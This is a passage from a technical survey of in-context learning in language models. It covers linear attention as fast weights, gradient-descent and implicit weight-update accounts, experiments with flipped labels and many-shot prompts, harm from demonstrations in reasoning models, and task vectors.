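Here $h_t$ is the current state, $\lambda$ sets how slowly old contents fade, and $\eta$ sets how strongly the network writes new ones. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber showed in 2021 that linear attention is equivalent to a fast-weight network, with $M$ as the fast weights.

In this work, the matrix is literally a temporary memory, because it holds information from the sequence only until the software resets it. The network computes fast weights anew from each context, unlike ordinary weights, which are fixed by training.

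Schlag and colleagues also reduced the interference by having the network write corrections instead of whole values, following an old learning method called the delta rule:

$$M \leftarrow M + \eta\,(v - Mk)\,k^\top$$

In the example with overlapping keys, the first pair gives $M = (2,0)$. This returns 2 for the key $(1,1)$, which is 1 too high. With $\eta = 1/2$, the correction changes $M$ to $(1.5, -0.5)$. The memory now returns the correct value for the new pair and 1.5 instead of 2 for the old one. The worst error has fallen from 3 to 0.5 because the update takes into account what the memory already returns for the new key.

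### Does training find gradient descent?

Linear attention matches a gradient step for any weights, including random ones. With random weights, the step still moves towards mapping the layer's keys to its values, but those keys and values may have nothing to do with the task. For the step to help with regression, the keys must encode the example inputs and the values must encode the outputs.

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, wrote down query, key and value matrices that make a single layer of linear attention perform one step of gradient descent. They then trained such a layer on random regression tasks, each with ten examples of ten numbers, to see whether it would learn the same solution. They compared it with one step of gradient descent, using the best step size they could find over 10,000 tasks.

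The two had the same error and made almost the same predictions. Once the researchers corrected for a difference in scale, the trained weights matched the hand-written ones, and a layer with the average of the two sets worked equally well. The trained and hand-written layers also got worse in the same way when inputs were larger than in training. The match in weights is better evidence than a match in accuracy alone.

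This evidence also concerns a very restricted network. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single layer of linear self-attention can do no better than one gradient step, so successful training could produce little else.

Deeper networks of linear attention did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues could match them with a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step:

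$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma X X^\top)\, x_j$$

Here $X$ holds the example inputs and $\gamma$ is a small number. The transformation shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most, which lets gradient descent progress more evenly. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) describes a related improvement in which the step size differs between directions.

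In these experiments each token contained both an input and its output, whereas in text they usually come one after the other. When von Oswald and colleagues put them in separate tokens, a two-layer network matched one gradient step instead of two. The first layer began to combine each token with its neighbour shortly before the network's accuracy jumped. The researchers concluded that this layer copies the input and output into one place, much like the previous-token head in an induction circuit, and that the second layer then takes the gradient step. They could not get this to work with linear attention in the first layer, so they used ordinary attention there.

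The match with gradient descent was still good but weaker once ordinary attention and the other standard parts of a transformer were restored. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) suggests that ordinary attention may learn to classify by kernel gradient descent, which compares examples using a more flexible measure of similarity than the plain product.

Different problems require different procedures. In *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) generated sequences in which each token depends on one of several earlier positions. The rule for how one token leads to another was the same in every sequence, so a network could store it in its weights. The network had to infer from the context how often each position was the one that mattered, because those proportions changed from sequence to sequence.

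D'Angelo and Flammarion constructed a three-layer transformer that estimates the proportions with one step of mirror descent, a variant of gradient descent for numbers that must add up to one. Mirror descent multiplies each proportion by a factor instead of adding to it. Networks they trained from scratch produced similar predictions and attention patterns, and deeper networks did about as well as several steps of mirror descent. The researchers also proved that the one-step answer is a first-order approximation of the best Bayesian prediction, so here too the learning account and the Bayesian account overlap.

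Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026), in *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to sort points into two groups from labelled examples. In one task the groups had different centres, so the best boundary was linear. In the other they had the same centre but different spreads, so the best rule depended on a point's distance from that centre. The transformers' accuracy was 78.3% on the first task and 83.0% on the second. A classifier given the true centres and spreads scored 84.6% and 84.0%, but this is a demanding standard because anyone with only the examples would have to estimate those values.

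The decision was already partly readable after an early layer in the first task, but only after the final layer in the second. This suggests that training produces different computations for different tasks, though Chaudhry and Gadkari stress that their evidence is correlational. The term "gradient descent" may accurately describe what only some of these networks do.

### From toy networks to language models

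In all these experiments, researchers either wrote the weights by hand or trained a network specifically to learn from examples. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), by Lingfeng Shen and colleagues, objects that such networks do not show what pretrained language models do. Hand-written weights show that the architecture can run a learning algorithm, and networks trained on millions of regression prompts show that training can find one when the whole training task rewards it. GPT-3 was trained on web pages and books, where learning to fit examples was at most one of many useful skills.

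The toy learners also respond differently from language models when researchers alter the examples. When Chaudhry and Gadkari shuffled the labels in the first task, accuracy fell to 49.6%, or chance, whereas most of Min and colleagues' language models lost only a few points. When Chaudhry and Gadkari removed information about each example's position, accuracy hardly changed, but language models can be very sensitive to the order of their examples.

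The difference in the effect of labels could arise because a language model has prior knowledge from pretraining, while the toy network had no prior knowledge of which group was which. A language model could still have a learning algorithm and combine its result with what it learned in pretraining. The sensitivity to order fits badly with least squares, which gives the same answer in any order, but better with a procedure that takes one gradient step per example.

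Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, had tried to show gradient descent in ordinary pretrained models. They began with the same algebra. With the exponential removed, the output of an attention head splits into a part from the query's own text and a part from the demonstrations:

$$o \approx (W_0 + \Delta W)\,q, \qquad \Delta W = \sum_i (W_V x_i)(W_K x_i)^\top$$

Here $W_0$ comes from the query's text, and the sum runs over the vectors $x_i$ of the demonstration tokens. Dai and colleagues interpret $\Delta W$ as a weight update and in-context learning as "implicit finetuning".

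To test this, they ran two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six classification datasets. They compared each model when given up to 32 demonstrations in the prompt with the same model fine-tuned on those demonstrations. To keep the two methods similar, they fine-tuned only the key and value matrices and went through the demonstrations once, in the same order as in the prompt.

One test used questions that a model got wrong without demonstrations but right after fine-tuning. With demonstrations in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, the two models got 86% and 89% of these right. Demonstrations and fine-tuning also changed the attention outputs in somewhat similar directions. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.19 for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger, compared with about zero for random changes.

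The overlap in answers is weaker evidence than it seems, because a high overlap may mean only that prompting works well. On the film reviews of SST-2, the smaller model with demonstrations answered 92% of those questions correctly, but it was also right on 93% of all the reviews. On SST-5, which grades reviews on a five-point scale, the figures were 67% and 45%, so overall accuracy doesn't explain all of the overlap there. Demonstrations were also much more effective than fine-tuning on SST-2, raising accuracy from 70.5% to 92.7%, while fine-tuning raised it only to 73.9%. If prompting is a kind of fine-tuning, it is very different from the kind that Dai and colleagues compared it with.

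Gradient descent often works better with momentum, which adds a fading average of past updates to each new one. As further support for their claim, they added a similar average of past values to attention, and the average accuracy of a 350-million-parameter model on six few-shot tests rose from 51.9% to 54.7%. The design may be useful, but it also gives recent tokens more influence, which could help language models for reasons unrelated to gradient descent.

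### An untrained model as a control

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) found a problem in how Dai and colleagues had measured similarity. Dai and colleagues scaled each attention output to the same length before calculating how much it had changed. The two changes being compared start from the same original vector, so the scaling can leave a trace of that vector in both and make them look alike. Deutch and colleagues showed that two unrelated random changes can score 0.25 this way if they are large enough. Without the scaling, the smaller model's average similarity fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

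They then ran the test on a model with random weights, which cannot learn from demonstrations. Its similarity scores for attention outputs matched or exceeded the trained model's on four of five datasets. On a second measure, which compared changes in the attention pattern, the trained model scored clearly higher on some datasets, such as SST-5 (0.31 against 0.05), but slightly lower on two others. If an untrained model scores this well, much of the similarity must come from the architecture or the measurement.

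Deutch and colleagues also point out that information moves differently in fine-tuning and in a forward pass. When a developer fine-tunes a 24-layer model, the change to layer 3 depends on error signals that travel back from layer 24. In a forward pass, layer 3 receives information only from layers 1 and 2, so it cannot make the same update.

They tried a version of gradient descent without this problem, in which each layer makes its own prediction of the next token and learns from its own error. This raised the average similarity from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for attention patterns. These scores are still low, so there is little evidence that demonstrations affect a language model as fine-tuning would.

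This criticism doesn't refute the more modest claim of von Oswald and colleagues. Their gradient descent trains a small model, such as a list of ten numbers, that exists only in the network's activations, whereas Dai and colleagues compared in-context learning with gradient descent on the language model itself. A pretrained model could train a small model in its activations without doing anything like gradient descent on itself, but experiments on regression can't establish that it does. In October 2026, Chlon and Huang still described the gradient-descent account as one of stylised models in *When Thoughts Become Memory*.

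### Context as a change to the weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, make a claim that sounds similar but also holds for pretrained models. They prove that a context has the same effect on a transformer block as a particular change to the weights of the block's MLP, the feed-forward part that comes after attention.

Let $a$ be the attention output for a query without the context, $a_C$ the output with it, and $W$ the first weight matrix of the MLP. The change is

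$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_C - a)\,a^\top}{\|a\|^2}$$

To check it, multiply the changed matrix by the output without the context. The factor $a^\top a$ cancels $\|a\|^2$, which leaves

$$(W + \Delta W)\,a = Wa + W(a_C - a) = Wa_C$$

The MLP therefore receives exactly what it would have received with the context present, and all later computation is the same. $\Delta W$ is a rank-one matrix, meaning one column multiplied by one row. It changes how the MLP responds to inputs along the direction of $a$, but not how it responds to inputs at right angles to $a$.

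The theorem has a few conditions:

- The attention output without the context, $a$, must not be zero.
- The attention output must reach the rest of the block only through $W$. In standard transformers a skip connection also carries it around the MLP, so the block needs a second change, which adds $a_C - a$ to a bias term (a list of constants that the MLP adds to its output).
- In a model with many blocks, each block needs its own changes.

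This formula gives the smallest of the many matrices that would have the same effect. Dherin and colleagues checked the result on a 10-layer transformer trained on regression. Its outputs agreed to about one part in a million whether it was given the context or the changed weights.

The theorem holds regardless of the prompt, the kind of attention, or the training. It holds even if a recurrent layer replaces attention, the prompt consists of random words, or the network's weights are random. This generality is a mathematical strength, but it limits what the theorem can explain, because the theorem applies equally to models that learn from demonstrations and to models that don't.

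Each token added to the context alters $\Delta W$ a little, and Dherin and colleagues also write these alterations as steps of gradient descent. They acknowledge that this is partly algebraic, because any series of additions to a matrix can be written as gradient steps on a suitably chosen loss. The important question is whether the steps reduce the error on the task. In their regression experiments, the implied changes pointed in much the same direction as those from real fine-tuning and reduced the error at a similar rate. They did not run this comparison on a language model.

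### Why the implied update is not stored

It is tempting to conclude from the theorem that a model writes its context into its weights. It doesn't, and a small example shows why. Let $W$ be the single row $(3,1)$, and suppose that the same context affects two queries as follows:

| | Attention output without context | With context | MLP input without context | With context | Required $\Delta W$ |
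|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 2) | 3 | 5 | (2, 0) |
| Query 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 4 | (0, 3) |

If we keep the change for query 1, the weights become $(5,1)$. Query 1 then gives 5 without the context, as it should. But query 2 still gives 1, as it would if there had never been a context. Each query needs its own change, and in a real model so does each new token the model generates.

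The formula for $\Delta W$ also contains $a_C$, the attention output with the context present, so calculating $\Delta W$ still requires the text or its key-value cache. Dherin and colleagues call the update "implicit" because the model never calculates it. The update is part of a different computation that would have given the same output.

With linear attention we can separate what lasts from what doesn't. The context adds $Mq$ to the attention output, where $M$ is the matrix of summed values and keys, so the formula becomes

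$$\Delta W = \frac{W M\, q\, a^\top}{\|a\|^2}$$

$M$ stays the same across queries, while $q$ and $a$ change. The memory is in $M$, or, with ordinary attention, in the full cache. The weight change is a way to describe what happens when a particular query reads that memory. Chlon and Huang likewise express a transformer's cache as a write to the weights, with step sizes that depend on the query.

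Fine-tuning, by contrast, produces one weight change that serves every query. Dherin and colleagues tried to approximate such a change, as have others who want to write context into weights permanently. They calculated the separate updates for up to 100 queries with the same context, then found the single matrix that best reproduced the effects of those updates. They tested this only on a one-layer transformer trained on regression. A matrix fitted to few queries worked mainly for those queries, but one fitted to more queries also came close to the right outputs for new ones.

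## Examples that contradict prior knowledge, and prompts with thousands of examples (2023–2025)

Ordinary demonstrations reveal little about whether a language model uses the rule in its prompt, because that rule gives the same answers as the one learned in pretraining. If a prompt labels praise as "positive", a model will call "a moving story" positive whether it learned this from the prompt or already knew it. In 2023 several groups ran a more direct test, using demonstrations that contradict what models learn in pretraining.

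Suppose a researcher reverses every label in a prompt of film reviews, so that praise is "negative" and complaints are "positive". A model that only recognises the task will still call "a moving story" positive, while a model that learns the rule in the prompt will call it negative. If the researcher scores the answers against the original labels, a model that usually gets 90% right will stay near 90% if it ignores the reversal and drop to about 10% if it learns it. A score near 50% could mean that the model follows the prompt half the time or that it is guessing.

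A milder test replaces the labels with meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", so a model can beat guessing only by using the pairs in the prompt. Yoo and colleagues had already tried this. In both tests, the model can still rely on pretraining to tell praise from complaint.

### Flipped labels and model size

Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, ran both tests on five families of models from OpenAI and Google, usually with 16 demonstrations per label. Small models mostly ignored flipped labels. Even when every label was wrong, their accuracy fell only a little and often stayed at or above chance. Some larger models followed the flipped labels. The average accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model tuned to follow instructions, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with all of them flipped. Reversing all its original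 answers would have given 9.7%. The accuracy of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%.

The original GPT-3 fell only to about 50%, even at its full size. It was also the largest model in Min and colleagues' study of random labels, so their models may have been too weak to show how much labels can matter.

Meaningless labels also hurt small models more than large ones. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, two smaller versions of Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, scored close to chance, while the largest scored above 80%. PaLM clearly beat chance only at 540 billion parameters. Jerry Wei and colleagues call this an emergent ability, but they used 100 questions per dataset and all-or-nothing scoring, so Schaeffer and colleagues' objection to such jumps applies here too.

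Flipped labels were nearly always harder to follow than meaningless ones. For one medium-sized model, the difference on film reviews was 74 points. Overriding an established meaning therefore seems harder than learning a new one.

The researchers also replaced words in the reviews and questions with other words at random. When they replaced every word, even the largest models did no better than guessing on almost all the datasets. So when the labels were "foo" and "bar", the models had mostly learned new names for distinctions they could already make.

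The models could rely less on prior knowledge in a test with numbers. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers, and the label depended on whether a hidden weighted sum of them passed a threshold. With 32 demonstrations, the largest Codex model beat guessing by 19 points and the smaller ones by at most 9. Parameter count alone doesn't explain the gap, because the three sizes of PaLM did about equally well on shorter lists. A standard classification program did at least as well as any of the language models.

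### What instruction tuning changes

Flan-PaLM is PaLM after instruction tuning. With meaningless labels, the smallest Flan-PaLM beat the smallest PaLM by 9.6 points. But no Flan-PaLM model scored below chance when all the labels were flipped, so none of them learned to reverse its answers. Jerry Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes models better at learning from the prompt, but strengthens their reliance on prior knowledge even more. This makes sense because the tuning examples use words like "positive" with their ordinary meanings, which rewards a model for relying on those meanings.

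The finding may not apply to all instruction tuning, since text-davinci-002 was also instruction-tuned and followed flipped labels well. The researchers could compare PaLM with Flan-PaLM directly, but they didn't know whether OpenAI's tuned and untuned models started from the same base.

### Separating recognition from learning

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, measured task recognition and task learning separately. They tested GPT-3, Meta's OPT and Meta's LLaMA, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 classification datasets, using three kinds of prompt. For the third kind, they labeled the categories with numbers and reassigned the numbers in every prompt, because even "0" turned out to suggest "negative". They also removed any wording that named the task.

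| Labels in the prompt | What they are meant to measure | Effect of larger models | Effect of more demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Recognition and learning together | Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises |
| Random | Recognition only | Roughly flat | Roughly flat |
| Arbitrary numbers | Learning only | Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises in large models |

Even the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 points with eight randomly labelled demonstrations, so recognising a task does not require a large model. When the labels were replaced with arbitrary numbers, small models gained almost nothing from extra demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models were as accurate with these numbers as with the correct labels, but the largest LLaMA was not. Learning improved less on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

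This division helps explain why earlier results disagreed. With small models and few demonstrations, most of the benefit comes from recognition, so random labels do little harm. As models and prompts grow, learning contributes more and wrong labels do more harm.

The measurements are harder to interpret than the table suggests. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, point out that a capable model might notice that the answers in a prompt are random and imitate this. If so, larger models could be better at recognizing the task yet score no higher with random labels, because they would also be better at learning that the labels are noise. The results for GPT-3 also conflict. Pan and colleagues found that the largest version learned arbitrary labels well, while Jerry Wei and colleagues found that it often did badly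 with "foo" and "bar", and they grouped it with the small models. The two groups used different datasets and prompts, but neither explains the contradiction.

Pan and colleagues add that a model might learn arbitrary labels by matching the pattern in the prompt to something from pretraining, which could be called an advanced form of recognition. The Bayesian account had the same difficulty, since the answer depended on how general a "task" can be.

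The two abilities may also compete during pretraining. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, measured both and found that the stronger the competition, the worse the models did at in-context learning overall. Toy networks showed a similar competition between using the context and using the weights.

### Preferences that demonstrations do not fully displace

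Accuracy doesn't fully measure how firmly a model has adopted a new rule. A model that gives the flipped answer a probability of 51% every time has the same accuracy as one that gives it 99%. Kossen and colleagues therefore tracked probabilities as well as accuracy when they tested LLaMA, Llama 2 and Falcon models on nine datasets, with every number of demonstrations that would fit in the context window. Random labels nearly always made the predicted probabilities worse, often when accuracy barely changed.

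With flipped labels, the models' accuracy rose well above guessing, which conflicts with Jerry Wei and colleagues' claim that small models don't change their predictions. But the models stayed less certain than with ordinary labels, and this gap eventually stopped shrinking as the prompt grew. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 was less certain with flipped labels on all nine datasets. Telling the models that the labels were flipped helped at first, but made no difference once the prompt had enough demonstrations. Models learned arbitrary labels such as "A" and "B" faster than flipped ones and more slowly than ordinary ones.

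The plateau is hard to explain with either the retrieval account or the idea of a general learning algorithm. Suppose that, as in the cities example, each demonstration multiplies the odds by four. Even if the odds start at 10,000 to 1 against the flipped task, that task becomes the more likely one at the seventh demonstration, and after 20 the odds in its favour are about 100 million to 1. A strong prior can delay the change, but it shouldn't keep the model's predictions uncertain permanently. If a Bayesian model allows for some wrong labels, its predictions would stay slightly uncertain, but they would be just as uncertain with ordinary labels.

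In another experiment, Kossen and colleagues changed the rule partway through the prompt. Some prompts switched from ordinary labels to flipped ones, others did the reverse, and others alternated. Once a model had seen equal numbers of both, its predictions tended to follow the more recent rule. The demonstrations therefore act as a memory in which recent entries have more influence, even when the older ones are still in the context.

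The researchers also gave the models private messages between two members of the team, and the models learned to identify who wrote each message with better-than-chance accuracy. The models could therefore learn new pairings, so their trouble with flipped labels came from having to replace old ones.

Kossen and colleagues thought more demonstrations were unlikely to close the gap in certainty, but they could not test this because no more would fit in their models' context windows. Longer context windows later made the test possible.

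### Hundreds and thousands of demonstrations

Many-shot prompts contain hundreds or thousands of demonstrations, as many as some fine-tuning datasets. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), Agarwal, Singh and colleagues tested them on Google's Gemini 1.5 and found that they improved on few-shot prompts in both classification and text generation. They also reported that many demonstrations could override pretraining biases that a few could not, which suggests that the plateau was partly due to short prompts.

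*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) reports similar experiments on open models with about 7 billion parameters. Four of its five classification datasets have at least 50 labels. In Banking-77, for example, the labels are categories of customers' messages to a bank, such as "top up failed". With a version of Llama 2 that accepts 80,000 tokens, going from 10 to 1,000 randomly chosen demonstrations raised accuracy by 36.8 points on average and by up to 50.8. The table gives the best accuracy that the original Llama 2 and the long-context version reached with random demonstrations.

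| Dataset | Possible labels | Llama 2 with 4,000 tokens | Llama 2 with 80,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (types of question) | 6 | 82.3% | 90.0% |
| TREC-fine (narrower types) | 50 | 61.4% | 77.2% |
| NLU (requests to an assistant) | 68 | 76.9% | 87.5% |
| Banking-77 | 77 | 56.4% | 88.1% |
| Clinic-150 (requests on many subjects) | 151 | 60.9% | 89.3% |

The long-context model had extra training to handle long inputs, so the number of demonstrations may not account for the whole difference. Still, the largest gains came on the two datasets with the most labels, as one would expect if the model needs to see how each label is used, since ten demonstrations can't cover 151 categories. The gain didn't come only from learning the label names, because the researchers' software restricted these models' answers to valid labels.

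Knowing the label names did matter for two much stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, which could answer freely. On Clinic-150, their accuracy kept improving as the number of examples grew beyond the usual few-shot range, partly because they invented fewer labels, but it soon levelled off. Strong models seem to need fewer demonstrations for a simple task like this.

Longer prompts also made the order of the demonstrations less important. Shuffling changed less than half as many answers with 1,000 demonstrations as with 10, so the objection that a rational learner should ignore order carries less weight for long prompts. But grouping 1,169 Clinic-150 demonstrations by label lowered accuracy by 25.7 points.

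More examples don't always help. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports that performance rose and then fell in every model it tested, with a sharp drop beyond 900 examples. In *AdapShot* (2026), the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on a set of science questions fell from 76% with 256 examples to 73% with 512. Bertsch and colleagues saw accuracy level off but never fall much, though they excluded tasks on which their models failed almost completely or got worse even in short prompts. Any general claim that models can use thousands of examples therefore depends on which tasks are tested.

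Training also affects how well a model uses many examples. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) tested a Qwen model on data from tables, with 8 to 512 examples in the prompt. On one dataset, the ordinary model couldn't make use of the extra examples, scoring 61% with 8 and 60% with 512. After continued pretraining meant to improve many-shot learning, it scored 56% with 8 and 84% with 512, compared with 91% for a random forest, a standard method for such data.

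Arithmetic is a harder test of prior knowledge than sentiment labels. *MatheMagic* (2025) changed the rules of arithmetic and asked models to infer the new rules from up to 512 examples. Without examples, the models scored about 20%, because the ordinary answer was still correct that often. GPT-5 improved steadily until about 32 examples and then levelled off. Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 17.4% with no examples and 19.4% with either 8 or 64. As with the flipped labels, the weaker model's answers continued to follow the ordinary rules.

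### Looking up similar examples

A long prompt may help because the model works out a better rule, or because the prompt is more likely to contain an example that resembles the query. Bertsch and colleagues first tested this by choosing examples with BM25, a search method based on shared words. With only one example in the prompt, choosing the one most similar to the query instead of a random one raised accuracy on Banking-77 by 51.5 points. With 1,500 examples, the advantage was only 4.9 points, presumably because a random set of that size already contains similar examples. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) likewise found, across 18 datasets, that having enough examples mattered more than selecting them carefully.

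Next they divided the prompt into blocks and let each demonstration attend only to its own block, the two blocks before it and the first block in the prompt. The query could still attend to everything. If the model gradually builds up a rule as it reads the demonstrations, this restriction should greatly reduce accuracy. On Banking-77, the model kept 95% of its accuracy with blocks of 50 demonstrations. Accuracy was close to zero with blocks of fewer than 10, so each demonstration does need some nearby demonstrations for context.

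Bertsch and colleagues conclude that long prompts help mainly because the model retrieves relevant examples from the context, not because it learns a better boundary between categories. In the retrieval account of few-shot learning, by contrast, the model retrieves a known task from its weights. Their result therefore supports the idea that examples act as a temporary memory. It also supports a simple kind of learning, since classifying a new case by its resemblance to stored ones is a long-established learning method.

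The block experiment doesn't rule out more elaborate learning, because it still let the query read the whole prompt. In the linear attention example, a layer matched a step of gradient descent without any pair attending to another, and a model could do something similar when the query reads the prompt.

### Predicting numbers with and without their names

Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2024), in *Learning vs Retrieval*, varied how much a prompt revealed about the subject instead of using examples that contradicted prior knowledge. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B to predict used car prices, US medical insurance costs, and Indian students' chances of admission to graduate school. Each prompt had 10, 30 or 100 examples, and each example listed up to three features, such as a car's mileage and fuel economy.

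In one version the prompt named the features and the quantity to predict. In another it called them "Feature 1", "Feature 2" and "Output", so the model had to find the relationship from the numbers. A third version kept the names but replaced the outputs in the examples with random numbers. The researchers also asked for predictions with no examples, supplying only the average and spread of the outputs.

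Examples with random outputs led to the worst predictions, and 100 such examples did more harm than 10. The models therefore used the outputs even when the names were enough for a sensible guess. When the outputs were true but the names were hidden, the models still did better than with no examples. Adding the names generally improved predictions further, most of all with 10 examples, but this advantage had largely disappeared by 100.

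To measure how much the names helped, Nafar and colleagues calculated the percentage by which they reduced the error of each prediction:

$$\text{KER} = \frac{|\hat{y}_{\text{hidden}} - y| - |\hat{y}_{\text{named}} - y|}{|\hat{y}_{\text{hidden}} - y|} \times 100$$

Here $y$ is the true value, and the other two terms are the predictions with names hidden and visible. If a car sold for \$20,000 and a model predicted \$26,000 without names and \$23,000 with them, the knowledge effect ratio (KER) would be 50%. The typical KER was close to zero for Indian admissions, a subject that the models handled poorly without examples and that was probably rare in their training data. For cars and insurance, the typical KER was highest with few examples.

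Nafar and colleagues therefore place in-context learning on a spectrum between retrieving knowledge and learning from examples. More examples move a model towards learning, while informative names move it towards retrieval. Combining a prior estimate with data in statistics produces much the same pattern, because the prior matters most when data is scarce. With 10 examples and visible names, the language models generally beat ridge regression and a random forest, which had no prior knowledge of cars or insurance. With 100 examples, all the methods did about equally well.

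Hiding the names may not have removed all prior knowledge. Extra features improved the language models' predictions on all but the Indian data, even when those features had little to do with the output. Nafar and colleagues suspect that the other datasets were in the models' training data and that the models matched the numbers to them. If so, some of the apparent learning from examples with hidden names was retrieval of knowledge from training.

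### When demonstrations make a model worse

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer, and developers train them to do this well by rewarding correct answers. Demonstrations can make these models perform worse. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which introduced a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that few-shot prompting consistently lowered the model's performance, and advises users to describe the problem and the output format without examples.

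One explanation was that the usual demonstrations, written for weaker models, contained worse reasoning than the new models could produce. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested this by using DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions as demonstrations. For each test question, they picked the most similar problems from a collection of 114,000. They tested three small Qwen3 models and two models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning.

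Every model did worse with demonstrations. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, three demonstrations lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points. Two of the models had been trained on reasoning in the same style as the demonstrations, so the drop is hard to reconcile with the idea that prompting works like further training on them.

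The models often treated a similar problem as the same problem. In one case, a demonstration split the digits 1 to 8 into two four-digit numbers so that each group of digits added up to about 18, and the model wrongly carried this step over to a question about divisibility by 22. In other cases, the model failed to adapt a useful method from the demonstration. The context clearly acted as a memory, but the model failed to learn from it, because it copied steps and applied them to the wrong problem.

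Wang, Liang and colleagues got better results by having models compare the demonstration problem with the new one, write down what carried over, and then solve the new problem without the demonstration's solution in view. This raised GPT-4.1's score on AIME 2025 from 34% to 48%. The worked solutions contained useful information, but the models needed an extra step to extract it.

A related problem occurs in simpler tasks, where correct demonstrations can make models perform worse. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues added phrases such as "I can't say" to the film reviews used as demonstrations and changed the labels to match. So many negations may lead a model to reverse its judgement of reviews that contain none. The harm was greater in smaller models and when more of the demonstrations had been rewritten.

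Tests published in 2026 don't support a general rule that demonstrations hurt newer models. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) asked GPT-5, which is a reasoning model, to predict which of two research ideas would work better. Three demonstrations made very little difference at any of three levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | No demonstrations | Three demonstrations |
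|---|---|---|
| Low | 57.65% | 57.89% |
| Medium | 59.61% | 59.03% |
| High | 61.10% | 60.41% |

In other cases, the effect of demonstrations depends on the model. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) compared five models on one task using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that counts both missed cases and false alarms. Two demonstrations raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B by 0.34 but lowered that of the larger Llama 3.3 70B by 0.27. A small Gemini model and GPT-4o mini gained slightly, while Llama 4 Scout did worse with every number of demonstrations tested than with none. None of the five was built mainly for reasoning, so the harm isn't limited to reasoning models.

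The models in these tests are weaker than the leading systems of late 2026, which may respond differently. DeepSeek's advice makes most sense for problems a model can already solve by its own reasoning, where a demonstration adds little and may be copied by mistake. It doesn't apply to invented arithmetic or a bank's own categories, because the model needs the examples to work out the right answer.

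## What the examples leave in the model's activations (2023–2026)

A model that classifies a bank customer's message by finding similar messages in its prompt has to keep the individual examples, but a short summary would be enough if the examples only show it which task to do. The key-value cache always holds the examples, though the model may never use some of the information stored there.

Researchers can try to read information out of the activations with a probe or a plot, as Akyürek and colleagues did for regression. If they succeed, the information is decodable, but the model may not use it. To find out whether it does, they have to change or remove some activations and see whether the answer changes.

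### Moving a task from one run to another

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether a single vector could stand in for all the demonstrations. They used seven open models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters and 18 simple tasks with one-token answers. Suppose the demonstrations are "Apple → Red" and "Lime → Green", and the query is "Corn →". The experiment has four steps:

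1. Give the model the demonstrations followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →".
2. Copy the vector at the last arrow after one of the middle layers. This is the task vector.
3. Give the model only "Corn →", and at the same layer replace the arrow's vector with the copy.
4. Let the remaining layers run and check whether the model answers "Yellow".

Without the dummy query, the copied vector might already contain the answer. The second run has no demonstrations, so the copied vector is its only source of information about them. Hendel and colleagues chose the layer by testing each one on separate questions, and the best one was a similar intermediate layer in every model.

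Averaged over the tasks, the models kept about 80 to 90% of their few-shot accuracy. With the query alone they reached only 10 to 20% accuracy. The results varied between tasks, as these figures for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA show:

| Task | Query alone | With task vector | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter of the alphabet | 31% | 100% | 94% |
| Lower case to capital letter | 0% | 94% | 100% |
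| Country to capital city | 17% | 84% | 86% |
| Last item in a list | 7% | 70% | 92% |
| French to English | 25% | 54% | 72% |
| Previous letter of the alphabet | 5% | 34% | 50% |

Hendel and colleagues also made 50 vectors for each task from different demonstrations and dummy queries. Vectors for the same task were closer together than vectors for different tasks, so a vector depended more on the task than on the particular examples.

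In another test, they left the demonstrations of one task in the prompt and inserted the vector for a different task. With demonstrations of the past tense and a vector for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other pairs of tasks, its output matched the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time. The later layers could still attend to the demonstrations, but the demonstrations usually didn't determine the output. For these tasks, the demonstrations seem to have most of their effect by the middle of the network.

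### Finding the attention heads responsible

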